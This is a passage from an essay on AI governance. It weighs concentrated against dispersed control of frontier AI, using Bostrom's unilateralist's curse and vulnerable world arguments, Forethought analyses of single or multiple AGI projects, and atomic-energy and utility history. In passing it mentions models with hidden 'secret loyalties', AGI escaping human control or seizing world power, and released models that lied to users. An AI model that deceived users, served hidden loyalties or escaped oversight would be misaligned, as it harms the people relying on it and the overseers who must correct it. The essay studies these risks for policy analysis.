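Adding more actors can raise the risk of harm even when they are not rivals. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people who all want what is best for everyone, each of whom could take some step alone. If the step is harmful and each person independently has a chance *p* of mistakenly judging it beneficial, the chance that at least one of *N* people takes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If each has a 10% chance of error, that is 41% for five people and 65% for ten.

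When many people can each take a risky step on their own, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. In 1859 many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, and it took only one, the grazier Thomas Austin, to do it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies this idea to AI and cites a count of 72 research programmes on general AI in 37 countries in 2020. Most of these programmes could never afford frontier compute. The argument supports concentrated control of compute because whoever controls the chips can limit how many people are able to take the risky step.

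However, letting one person decide is a poor way to avoid the curse. The next table compares four decision rules for the same five people, assuming that each person also has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a beneficial step.

| Who decides | Chance of taking a harmful step | Chance of blocking a beneficial one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five can go ahead | 41% | 0.001% |
| One person decides for all | 10% | 10% |
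| A majority of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

A majority vote does more than ten times better than a single controller on both counts. The last row shows a risk in designing accountable institutions, because giving many overseers a veto creates the same curse in reverse. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council veto as an example.

As with Condorcet's majorities, these gains disappear if people make the same mistakes, for example because five developers all rely on the same flawed test. The outcome also depends on who votes. Bostrom and colleagues mainly consider a vote among those able to take the step, but they describe a case in which two of three such actors are in favour while almost all of the millions of people affected are against. They suggest that everyone affected might deserve a vote on moral grounds.

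*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* generally advises people to act alone less often, but it also discusses the most obvious objection, that acting alone is sometimes right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access would presumably have opposed the leak. An online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, defends unilateral action more broadly. The objection is especially relevant to a secretive laboratory. If no outsider could question its leaders, a leak by an employee might be the only way for anyone else to learn of a mistake.

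### Harm that nobody can undo

Popper's method of trial and error fails if the first mistake is final. Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis considers the extreme case, comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn, where one black ball would destroy the civilisation that drew it. A nuclear bomb that anyone could build from household materials would have been a black ball. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom* reproduces his definition of the hypothesis, which is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition".

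*Civilizational Vulnerabilities*, a reader's summary, says Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. His semi-anarchic condition includes the inability of states to stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes. Leaving that condition would take much stronger policing and global governance.

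If the hypothesis is true, small reductions in risk matter a great deal. Suppose dispersed control of powerful AI carried a 2% chance of irreversible disaster each year, and concentrated control 1%. The chance of avoiding such a disaster for 50 years would be 36% under dispersed control and 61% under concentrated control. That difference might justify accepting a slow, unfair or wasteful controller.

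But permanent tyranny couldn't be undone either. If concentrated control also carried a 1% chance each year that the controllers would make themselves impossible to remove, the chance of avoiding both outcomes for 50 years would fall to 37%, erasing nearly all of its advantage. Nobody knows the real figures. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique of Bostrom, quotes Bostrom's view that his vulnerable world hypothesis supports surveillance and global governance only in proportion to how likely it is to be true.

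Prevention also requires someone with the power to stop a dangerous project, and that person can be accountable. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development, but asks what would make a government project safer. Under the proposals, Congress would empower a board of technical experts to approve or reject new training runs. The project would have to make a positive case for safety before each new stage, and both its leaders and its technical staff could start an emergency pause. Employees who disagreed could raise their concerns through a protected channel that had to record and resolve them.

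Concentrating control removes reckless competitors, but it makes the remaining developer's mistakes more dangerous, because no one could stop a sole controller that wrongly believed its model was safe. A board that examined the controllers' judgement would act before the harm occurred, which elections cannot do.

### Customers who leave and rivals who copy

Many defenders of private control don't want a single controller. They argue that competition corrects companies well enough without voters. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to an organisation that is getting worse: people can leave (exit) or complain (voice). People can leave without an election or a majority. A company that pays too much for chips can move to another cloud provider, and the first provider learns from the lost revenue that something is wrong.

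Friedrich Hayek explained in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) why competition between companies might work better than central planning. Much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, and is scattered among people who could never report all of it to a planner. Prices let these people act on what they know, and companies can copy whatever works for a rival. For decisions about price and everyday quality, this process can be faster than any public inquiry.

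Customers have a choice of models. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, found that the largest provider on OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests to many different models, had 19% of usage. The market's concentration score was about 1,150, roughly what nine equal companies would produce, while a monopoly would score 10,000. These figures probably overstate how easily most customers can switch, because people use OpenRouter in order to switch. Developers have less choice of compute. Anthropic has made such large commitments to Google's chips that it could hardly move to another supplier within a month.

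Customers' ability to leave an AI provider doesn't protect people who are harmed but aren't customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI systems that let users create intimate images of people without their consent. The victims have no subscription to cancel. The report concludes that companies may therefore invest too little in preventing such harms, particularly when the damage is delayed or hard to trace. Neighbours of a data centre and victims of an AI-assisted attack are in the same position.

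Customers also can't punish a company for a flaw they don't notice, and a model might behave well in daily use but badly in rare situations that matter much more. Even customers who notice may find that every rival has the same flaw, or that the harm is over before they can switch. Hirschman pointed out that exit can also weaken voice, since the customers who care most about quality tend to leave first. A lazy monopolist may welcome their departure because they are also its loudest critics.

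Exit therefore corrects problems with prices and visible quality, but not most safety problems. The argument from exit also conflicts with the arguments about races, secrecy and final harm, because exit requires several competing companies and those arguments support having as few as possible. Anyone who relies on all of these arguments needs to explain how a single controller could have competitors.

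### One Western project or several?

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined this trade-off in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They define centralising as merging all Western projects or closing all but the leading one. Companies that all needed a regulator's permission for new training runs would still count as separate projects.

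Davidson and Hadshar expect a single project to reduce racing within the West, though perhaps not by much, because if there were several projects, governments could regulate them and companies might compete to be safer. The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling chips could give the United States a longer lead and so more time to pause, but a merger might provoke China to centralise and speed up.

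The most obvious advantage of a single project is security. It would have fewer systems to guard, and Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights. One critic of the essay illustrated the problem with made-up numbers. If thieves have a 50% chance of success against one project, and a 33% chance against each of three because they must divide their efforts, they have a 70% chance of succeeding against at least one of the three. By the same arithmetic, three projects would be as secure as one only if each reduced the thieves' chance to about 21%.

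One reply is that the government could probably provide strong security for two to five projects. A single project could also have more staff than all the separate companies together, and so more people who might leak, and its importance would attract more serious attacks. On this view, the overall effect on theft is unclear. A single project would not have to be unaccountable, though secrecy makes oversight harder, as the history of atomic energy shows.

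Davidson and Hadshar think the main drawback of a single project is that it concentrates power. It would have no competitors with the skill to expose its wrongdoing, and no competitive pressure to sell the public better models. It would also be closer to the president. Its leaders might find it easier to build in secret loyalties, which are hidden tendencies for a model to serve a few people. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively conclude that centralising would be bad overall, though they stress that the question is very uncertain. They also think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

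#### The critics' replies

The most developed criticism compares each project to another draw from Bostrom's urn. If each new AGI carries an independent risk of escaping human control, and one such system could overpower the good ones, the world should run as few projects as possible. The paper answers that more projects also mean more attempts at solving the problem, and that one laboratory with a good solution could share it or show that safe development was commercially possible. It argues that five projects, two of which had solved the problem, would be better than one project with a two-in-five chance of having solved it.

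Whether one AI project is safer than several depends on whether defence or attack is easier. Having several projects helps if one safe AI can protect the world from a dangerous one, but hurts if a single dangerous system is enough to cause disaster. One author, apparently Davidson, accepted that having several projects could become the worse option once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world.

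Other commenters questioned whether one project would be well run. One argued that thousands of small decisions about staff, data and failed training runs determine progress, so the best of several competing companies would probably be better managed than a single project. Another blamed decades of slow progress in fusion energy on a faction that won most of the public money for one type of reactor. A third replied that advances in magnets and materials better explain fusion's recent revival, and that fusion's difficulty may have led to central funding. Some readers thought slower progress would be an advantage, and one noted that a government could pause one project more easily than many.

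Later experience weakened the authors' assumption that customers would reward safety. A critic observed that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that many users, including the critic, had switched to them anyway because they were more capable. One of the authors replied that this was evidence against the assumption, but that a government project would probably be little better by default. That author had also become more worried about races, and now thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

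### Lock-in

Any of these arrangements could turn out to be a mistake, so it matters whether people could reverse it. An arrangement is locked in when reversing it would require unacceptable sacrifices. Past rulers needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to cooperate. A controller with enough advanced AI might need far fewer of them and could then ignore elections, courts and strikes.

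Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a speculative scenario in which the first project to build AGI could become a world government without anyone choosing one. The project would decide whose instructions its systems follow. If those systems rapidly improved themselves, the project might gain an overwhelming advantage over everyone else and use it to disarm other powers or keep them from building their own AI, unless other countries intervened in time. The scenario depends on progress being very fast and staying within one organisation.

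The authors think a private company is the least likely to reach that position, since its own government could take it over. They still prefer a government-led project, because company law was never designed to restrain political power. They would rather have several democratic governments lead it than one, so that the others could resist if any turned authoritarian, and they want the arrangement to expire after a fixed time. They hold these recommendations weakly and offer them only for this scenario.

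*All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by someone who works on AI safety, rejects the idea that the right people could safely hold concentrated power. The author accepts that the risks of AI are real, but notes that Soviet spies and terrorists were real too, and that governments used both threats to take away freedoms in ways many people later regretted. The author also doubts that centralised means can lead to a decentralised future. The historical comparison doesn't show that the danger from AI is as limited as those threats were, but it is a good reason to ask who could end emergency powers once the emergency was over.

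An expiry date would not be enough. Davidson and Hadshar ask what would stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks once it became powerful, and the same question applies to a consortium whose term has run out. Its members could enforce the deadline only if they had kept some power of their own, such as chips on their own territory or copies of the model weights.

Davidson and Hadshar suggest several ways to preserve that kind of power. A single project could be limited to training and safety-testing the basic model, while competing companies adapted it and sold access. If several projects remained, the leader could be required to sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with less than a tenth of the effective compute used for its best one. That would help rivals compete with the leader, but it would also give thieves more copies to steal.

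## Atomic energy under public and private control

An army, a civilian agency, private companies and a closed state ministry have all run atomic programmes, and in 1946 the United States proposed putting the most dangerous work under international ownership. Enough records are now public to establish when the people in charge of these programmes learned of their worst mistakes and when they corrected them.

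### The Atomic Energy Commission and its overseers

The US Army built the first atomic bombs in the secret wartime Manhattan Project. In 1945 the War Department drafted a bill that would have kept the military closely involved in the programme, but Congress preferred a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon. The resulting *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put the production, ownership and use of fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that fuel bombs and reactors) under government control. From January 1947 a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran both the weapons programme and peaceful research. The president appointed its members with the Senate's consent, and Congress could question them or change the law, so the AEC was accountable by Bovens's definition.

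The 1946 Act also continued the Manhattan Project's rigid controls on information, according to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* recounts that McMahon's bill at first reflected the scientists' wish for openness, but late changes added heavy punishments for spreading nuclear secrets. The usual argument for leaving nuclear work to a few people is that it protects weapon designs. But the secrecy rules also left voters, journalists and most legislators unable to judge what the AEC did.

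Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, whose 18 members could see atomic secrets on behalf of everyone else. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, written in 2004 amid proposals for a similar committee to oversee the intelligence agencies, describes how powerful it became. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to keep it "fully and currently informed", and from 1951 some decisions had to wait 30 days while the committee considered them. Its senators used confirmation hearings to extract promises from new AEC chairmen. Other legislators knew very little. Senator Stuart Symington had served for years on the Senate Armed Services Committee but learned how many atomic weapons the country had only after he joined the Joint Committee in 1971.

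The committee used this power mainly to make the AEC move faster. Its members shared a commitment to developing nuclear power, and from late 1949 they generally pressed a "willing but cautious" AEC to expand. They also helped make the decisions they were supposed to review, which gave them little reason to condemn those decisions afterwards. Representative Craig Hosmer, a member, complained in 1960 that there was only a "shadowy and blurred" understanding of which policy matters belonged to the committee and which to the AEC. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry".

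This history is a reason to be wary of proposals to let a few legislators with security clearance oversee AI laboratories. The Joint Committee had more access and power than any such body is likely to get, but it lacked members who doubted the programme, and outsiders did not know enough to challenge its members.

### Fallout

A nuclear explosion near the ground draws up soil, and radioactive material sticks to the particles. Wind carries them until they settle or rain washes them down, sometimes hundreds of miles away. Cows then eat contaminated grass, and children drink milk containing radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid gland.

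The AEC began testing bombs in Nevada on 27 January 1951. Within days Kodak detected radioactive snow at Rochester, New York, and complained, because radiation fogs film. The AEC agreed to warn film manufacturers where fallout was likely to land, but did not warn families who drank milk. Olson's theory of small, organised groups predicts this result, and here the parents also didn't know they had anything to complain about.

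In the spring of 1953, nuclear tests dropped fallout on the town of St George, Utah, and thousands of sheep died in the region. The Atomic Energy Commission denied that radiation was responsible, and the government won the ranchers' lawsuit in 1956. In 1982 the judge in that case concluded that officials had deceived his court, but an appeals court disagreed.

Foreign victims were harder to keep quiet. In the Bravo test in the Pacific on 1 March 1954, a hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the predicted force. Fallout contaminated inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat with 23 men on board. The AEC published a general account of fallout almost a year later. By then its researchers were secretly collecting human tissue from around the world to measure how much fallout people had absorbed, and they used a cover story to obtain the bones of stillborn babies. A later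 official inquiry found clearer evidence of a public relations motive for this secrecy than of a national security motive.

Voters had one direct chance to respond, in the 1956 presidential election, when the Democratic candidate, Adlai Stevenson, proposed ending hydrogen bomb tests and lost heavily to President Dwight Eisenhower. But testing had become a public issue. The Joint Committee held long open hearings on fallout in 1957, and from 1958 a citizens' group in St Louis collected children's baby teeth to measure the radioactive strontium in them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the United States soon followed. A treaty banning tests in the atmosphere took effect in October 1963.

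Correction took 12 years and nine months from the first Nevada test, and detection accounted for little of that time. Scientists disagreed in good faith about how much harm small doses caused, and American officials feared falling behind if only the United States stopped testing. But by September 1957 the AEC had shown that it could contain a test underground, and it still resumed atmospheric testing in 1962. Scientists at the National Cancer Institute later estimated that fallout from Nevada would cause about 49,000 thyroid cancers, with a range of 11,000 to 212,000.

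American protest helped put a ban on the agenda, but democratic pressure was not the only cause of the treaty. The Soviet Union stopped at the same time, though its citizens had no such influence, and the ban would not have lasted without an agreement between the rivals.

### The radiation experiments

From 1945 to 1947, Manhattan Project researchers injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body retains and excretes it, so that they could set safe limits for weapons workers. The main account is the *Final Report* (1995) of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which President Bill Clinton appointed in 1994 to investigate this and other government research. The committee concluded that none of the patients stood to benefit medically from the plutonium and that most were unlikely to have consented. It could not establish whether the injections had physically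 harmed anyone.

The AEC learned of the injections as soon as it took over the programme, and in one respect it responded quickly. In April 1947 its general manager, Carroll Wilson, ruled that experiments must offer some hope of helping the patient, and that two doctors must certify in writing that the patient understood and agreed. In November he required "informed consent in writing". These rules were demanding for a time when doctors often experimented on patients without telling them.

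The AEC also kept the earlier injections secret. In February 1947 one of its declassification officers warned that a report on two of the patients could bring a "devastating lawsuit". In a memo that year, which Deseret News quoted in *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994), the AEC ordered staff to classify documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". According to Mark Goodman, writing for the American Physical Society, the AEC's insurance branch then gained a formal role in deciding what to declassify.

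The new ethical rules made older records more embarrassing and their disclosure less likely. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that the AEC would declassify only experiments that had met the conditions in Wilson's letters. All 17 plutonium injections carried out before the letters had violated those conditions, so they stayed secret.

Few researchers seem to have heard about the standard, because the AEC barely distributed it. Between 1953 and 1957, doctors in Boston working with an AEC laboratory injected uranium into 11 dying patients. One was an accident victim who arrived unconscious and whom nobody ever identified. One investigator testified in 1995 that his practice was to tell patients everything the doctors knew, but the accident victim could not have consented.

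The AEC's report on the plutonium injections remained closed to the public until 1971. When researchers examined survivors in 1973, AEC officials misled one survivor's doctor and the relatives of dead patients by saying the study concerned past medical treatment. The AEC held an internal inquiry the following year, a House subcommittee published a critical report in 1986, and Clinton's committee finished its work in October 1995.

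How long correction took therefore depends on which error one counts. The AEC took about four months to decide that injections without consent were wrong, and about ten years to stop sponsoring injections of this kind. A full public account took nearly 49 years, and by then Congress had long since abolished the AEC. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments believed that the research could have met its goals ethically, since people had written to the AEC offering to be subjects. Openness would have led to some lawsuits and embarrassment, but the programme could probably still have obtained the data.

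### Why Congress split the commission

In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own and run reactors under licences from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The AEC then had to both promote nuclear power and decide whether each plant was safe enough to build. Whenever it refused a licence or required an expensive safeguard, it slowed the industry it was supposed to create.

Courts and outside scientists exposed the conflict before Congress acted. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC had failed to carry out the new law on environmental reviews. In public hearings that began in 1972, some experts from the AEC's own laboratories said they doubted whether emergency cooling systems would work. Members of Congress were also increasingly worried about safety, and some on the Joint Committee began to question its commitment to nuclear energy.

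In October 1974 President Gerald Ford signed a law that abolished the AEC. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, and a separate agency took over research and development. The 1973 oil crisis helped bring about the split, because the administration wanted one agency to develop every kind of energy. Congress abolished the Joint Committee in August 1977.

Legislators took 20 years to correct a conflict of interest they had written into the law. A publicly owned stake in AI companies could create the same conflict, because a government that profits from each new model would have a financial reason to approve it. The Sanders bill includes safety duties, but its payments to citizens would still depend on the companies' success.

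### Three Mile Island

Private operators made mistakes too, and separating the regulator from the promoter did not prevent the worst accident at a private American plant. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes how a reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted on 28 March 1979.

1. At about 4 a.m. the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, but its fuel stayed hot.
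2. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve then stuck open, although instruments in the control room indicated that it had closed.
3. Cooling water escaped through the valve as steam. No instrument measured the water level around the fuel, and a misleading reading elsewhere suggested that there was plenty.
4. The operators reduced the flow of emergency cooling water to avoid overfilling the system. The water level fell, and the fuel overheated.

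About two million people nearby received an average dose of one millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Later studies found no detectable effect on health.

President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. It reported in October 1979, seven months after the accident at Three Mile Island. The operators had made the accident much worse, but the commission traced their mistakes to poor training and unclear instructions. It also found that the company that designed the reactor, Babcock & Wilcox, had good reason to expect trouble. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at its plants, and it had not told its customers. In September 1977, an incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had followed part of the same sequence. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior Babcock & Wilcox engineer had asked for clearer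 instructions to operators, but the warning "fell between the cracks".

The NRC had not passed on the lessons of Davis-Besse either. The Kemeny Commission thought some of the AEC's enthusiasm for promoting nuclear power had survived at the NRC. It recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, but Carter kept the five-member commission and strengthened the chairman's powers instead.

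Within days of the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC sent new instructions to plants with Babcock & Wilcox reactors. It later required better training and instruments, immediate notification of significant events, and at least two resident inspectors for each plant. The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect its members and share information about failures. Companies had a selfish reason to cooperate, since another accident at any plant would have threatened all of them. Their liability was a weaker incentive because Congress had capped it in 1957.

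### Chernobyl

The Soviet government designed, built, ran and regulated its own reactors. One type, the RBMK, used rods that slowed the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. Most rods had a length of graphite below the absorbing part. When operators withdrew one of these rods completely, the graphite sat in the middle of the reactor with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. Pushing the rod back in replaced this water with graphite, which absorbs fewer neutrons, so the reaction briefly sped up at the bottom of the reactor. Full insertion took 18 seconds. If almost all the rods were out, inserting them for an emergency shutdown could therefore start a runaway reaction.

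The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), often called INSAG-7, traces how warnings went astray.

- An accident at a reactor near Leningrad in 1975 showed that this type could become unstable. The staff at Chernobyl, in Ukraine, never learned its nature or causes.
- In February 1977 the chief designer proposed a change that would have offset the rod problem. Most plants did not make it.
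- Fuel failed at Chernobyl's first reactor in 1982, and again little changed.
- In late 1983, tests on two new reactors revealed the rod defect directly. One was at Ignalina in Lithuania, and the other was the fourth reactor at Chernobyl.
- In 1984 the design organisation told every plant that it intended to limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely. Nobody imposed the limit, "and apparently the matter was forgotten".

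On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl's fourth reactor ran a test with nearly all the control rods withdrawn. They knew of a rule requiring the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the reactor, but they thought its purpose was to keep power evenly spread. The instrument that calculated this number was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes. Someone pressed the emergency shutdown button, and the reactor exploded seconds later. Investigators still can't be certain that the rods were the final cause.

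In Vienna that August, Soviet officials told foreign experts that the operators had broken the rules, but did not mention the rod defect. Analysts abroad then worked out that such an effect would explain the explosion, and Soviet experts acknowledged it in 1987. A Soviet commission reported in 1991 that the reactor had violated the country's own safety standards, and that several of the actions officials had blamed the operators for had broken no rule. The IAEA accepted most of this, but still criticised the operators for improvising when the test went wrong.

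After the Chernobyl accident, Soviet engineers redesigned the control rods, cut their insertion time to 12 seconds and added an emergency system that acts in less than 2.5 seconds. They had proposed several of these changes before the accident. The IAEA's advisers concluded that independent reviewers would "surely" have found the defects, but the Soviet regulator was not independent and could not resist pressure to produce electricity.

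### Comparing the delays

The next table shows how long each error took to correct after the people in charge had a clear warning. It leaves out the time taken to detect the error, because it is often impossible to date the start of an error precisely.

| Error | Who was in control | Clear warning | Error corrected | Full public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallout from Nevada | Public agency, in secret | January 1951 | October 1963 (almost 13 years) | 1997 (46 years) |
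| Injections without consent | Public agency, in secret | February 1947 | 1957 (10 years) | October 1995 (nearly 49 years) |
| Stuck valves and poor instructions | Private companies with a public regulator | September 1977 | April 1979 (a year and a half) | October 1979 (2 years) |
| Defective control rods | Soviet state | Late 1983 | From 1986 (about two and a half years) | 1991 (7 years or more) |

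The delays in correcting the two reactor errors look short only because accidents ended them. Nobody knows how long Babcock & Wilcox or the Soviet designers would otherwise have ignored their engineers. The difference between a year and a half and two and a half years is therefore poor evidence for accountable control, and the Soviet delay exceeds ten years if counted from the Leningrad accident.

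Accountability made a clearer difference after the accidents. An independent American commission published its criticism of the company and the regulator within seven months. The Soviet government gave the world an incomplete explanation, and its experts took five years to correct it fully. The gap mattered for safety because operators of the remaining reactors needed to know what could make those reactors explode.

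The American record is worst where officials were formally accountable but secrecy kept outsiders from holding them to account. None of the eight presidents between Harry Truman, who was in office in 1947, and Clinton produced a full account of the injections. The time-to-correction formula rests on the assumption that new people will correct an error their predecessors refused to correct. They may not if they never learn of it or if they inherit the same reasons to hide it. The Soviet Union was similarly secretive after a tank of nuclear waste exploded near the town of Kyshtym in 1957. It moved thousands of people away but did not admit the accident until 1989, 32 years later. In these cases, a secret programme in a democracy was no better at admitting its mistakes than one in a dictatorship.

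Other differences complicate the comparison. Operators and designers made serious mistakes in both accidents, but the American one did far less harm because the reactor had a strong containment building that held in most of the radioactive material. Chernobyl's reactor had only partial containment. The United States could also more easily close plants for repairs. And both secret American errors arose in a weapons programme during the Cold War, when officials believed that delay could lead to defeat in a war. A British case suggests that military pressure matters. After a fire at the Windscale plutonium plant in 1957, an elected government withheld the full inquiry report until 1988, partly to protect nuclear cooperation with the United States.

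These cases are also a biased sample, because historians can study only errors that someone eventually revealed. The table would therefore omit any arrangement that hid all its mistakes.

### A plan for international ownership

In March 1946 the State Department published a plan to prevent an arms race. Dean Acheson, a senior official there, chaired the committee responsible, and David Lilienthal, later the AEC's first chairman, led its expert advisers. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas.

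The Acheson–Lilienthal report noted that a country that makes reactor fuel has already done much of the work needed to make a bomb, so inspectors in a national plant would have to judge the owners' intentions. It therefore proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant, while countries could operate safer facilities under licence. Any national enrichment plant would then break the rules, whatever its purpose. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would have time to respond.

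The financier Bernard Baruch presented an altered version to the United Nations that June. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted all bombs banned and destroyed before controls were set up, and it refused to give up the veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council never adopted it, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

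Baruch's position on the veto gave Soviet diplomats an easy reason to object, but the original plan would probably have failed too. It also left the United States with its bombs during the transition, and it required Joseph Stalin to let foreigners own Soviet mines and travel through a closed country. He had already ordered his scientists to build a bomb as fast as possible. Majority voting also didn't appeal to the Soviet government, which expected to lose because most UN members then sided with the United States. An international body accountable to a majority of its members can still look like concentrated control to the rest.

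### How far the comparison applies to compute

AI chips, like nuclear material, have a short supply chain and need large sites that are hard to hide. The United States dominates AI compute, as it once had all the atomic bombs, so any plan for international control would face Baruch's problem of who gives up an advantage first.

Ownership of the hardware would achieve less with AI than with atomic energy. A thief can copy a model's weights but not a kilogram of uranium, and a bomb needs a minimum amount of fissile material, while the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Chips also have many more harmless uses than enriched uranium, which makes a complete ban on national or private ownership harder to justify. In 1946 the American government owned the entire atomic program and had to decide how much to release, whereas today it would have to take control from companies that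 already have customers, shareholders and lobbyists.

The comparison with AI is closer on the flow of information. Several AI companies use similar training methods and chips, so a near miss at one may warn of an accident at another, as the one at Davis-Besse did. A company that fears lawsuits has the same reason for secrecy as the AEC's insurance branch had. Requiring companies to report near misses to a regulator, and the regulator to pass the reports on, would address this problem directly without public ownership.

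Outsiders may find AI errors harder to detect than fallout. Kodak detected fallout from the AEC's tests on its own film, and citizens of St Louis detected it in teeth. Anyone can test a model that a company has released, but outsiders can't test one that it uses only internally. AI also allows less time, because a developer can release several generations of models in a year and a half, the shortest delay in the table.

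Much therefore depends on whether governments treat frontier AI as a civilian industry or a weapons programme. If it remains civilian, Three Mile Island is the closer precedent, and accountable control could work reasonably well once a failure became visible. A secret national project would more closely resemble the bomb tests and the plutonium injections, and a civilian head and a congressional committee would not be enough to make it correct its mistakes.

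## Electricity, telephones, satellites and the human genome

Atomic programmes operated under secrecy and the threat of war, so they are a poor guide to how public control works in a civilian industry. Power companies, telephone networks, satellites and gene databases have more in common with commercial AI compute. They cost a lot to build, other industries depend on them, and their owners can often shut out rivals. Researchers also have data on prices, patents and publications in these fields.

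### Public and private electricity

American electricity is one of the few large industries in which governments and private companies both sell the same product. Legal Planet's *Who Should Own Our Electric Utilities?* (2023) gives the example of Los Angeles. The city owns its Department of Water and Power, and the mayor appoints the five commissioners who govern it, subject to confirmation by the city council. Investors own the neighbouring utility, Southern California Edison, but a state commission regulates its rates. Public officials therefore influence prices at both. Comparing the two can show whether public ownership does better than regulated private ownership, but not what an unregulated private monopoly would charge.

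The economist John Kwoka (2002), in *Governance Alternatives and Pricing in the U.S. Electric Power Industry*, compared prices across the country and found that publicly owned utilities charged significantly less, with households benefiting most. Kwoka adjusted for costs and subsidies, which matters because public utilities have some advantages unrelated to good management, such as the right to issue tax-exempt bonds.

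The evidence on costs is more mixed. Kwoka (2005), in *The comparative advantage of public ownership*, found that private companies generated electricity more cheaply, while public ones generally had lower costs in distribution, which means delivering power to customers. Kwoka relates this to a theory about what a contract can specify. A kilowatt-hour is easy to define and measure, so a profit-seeking owner can cut the cost of producing one without harming anyone. Good customer service is harder to specify in advance, and an owner who profits from every saving may cut costs in ways that make service worse. If the same division held for AI compute, private companies would be better at building and running data centres, and public bodies might be better at deciding who gets time on them.

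The gap between public and private electricity prices was small in 1935 and negligible in 1940, according to *Ownership and the Price of Residential Electricity*, a study of more than 15,000 American markets. The study's explanation is that private companies kept their prices down because towns could switch to public ownership. If that is right, simple price comparisons understate what public ownership achieves, because the possibility of it also held down private prices. A public compute programme might likewise hold down private owners' prices without serving many customers itself. But the threat has to be believable, and a town in 1935 could afford a power station much more easily than most governments today could afford a frontier data centre.

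A difference in performance between long-established public and private utilities is also weak evidence about the benefits of converting one into the other. An opinion piece in Utility Dive accepts that public and private power have both performed satisfactorily overall in the United States, but argues that switching to public power would fail a cost-benefit test because of practical obstacles. A government that bought existing data centres would face similar obstacles, including the purchase price.

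### The Tennessee Valley Authority

In May 1933 Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned corporation, to modernise one of the country's poorest regions. The TVA built dams, roads and a 650-mile canal, and sold electricity at reduced rates, mainly to municipal utilities and cooperatives. In the early 1950s the federal subsidy was worth about 10% of the average household's income. Congress required the power system to pay for itself from 1959.

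It is hard to know what would have happened without the TVA. In *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push*, Kline and Moretti (2013) compared TVA counties with counties in six other regions where Congress had considered setting up similar authorities, but the bills failed because of infighting. They also compared them with the rest of the South and the rest of the country. After adjusting for 38 county characteristics from before the programme began, they found that the TVA counties and the others had followed similar trends between 1900 and 1940, which suggests that the comparison was fair.

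Between 1940 and 1960, employment in both farming and manufacturing grew roughly 10 to 12 percentage points faster per decade in the TVA region. The farm jobs disappeared after the subsidies ended, but factory jobs kept growing for another 40 years, and family incomes appear to have risen because factories paid better than farms.

#### Were local gains national gains?

A region can gain jobs by taking them from somewhere else. Factories also tend to be more productive when they are near other factories, because they share workers and ideas, so a place that loses a factory also loses some productivity. The country gains from the move only if the factory helps its new neighbours more than it helped its old ones.

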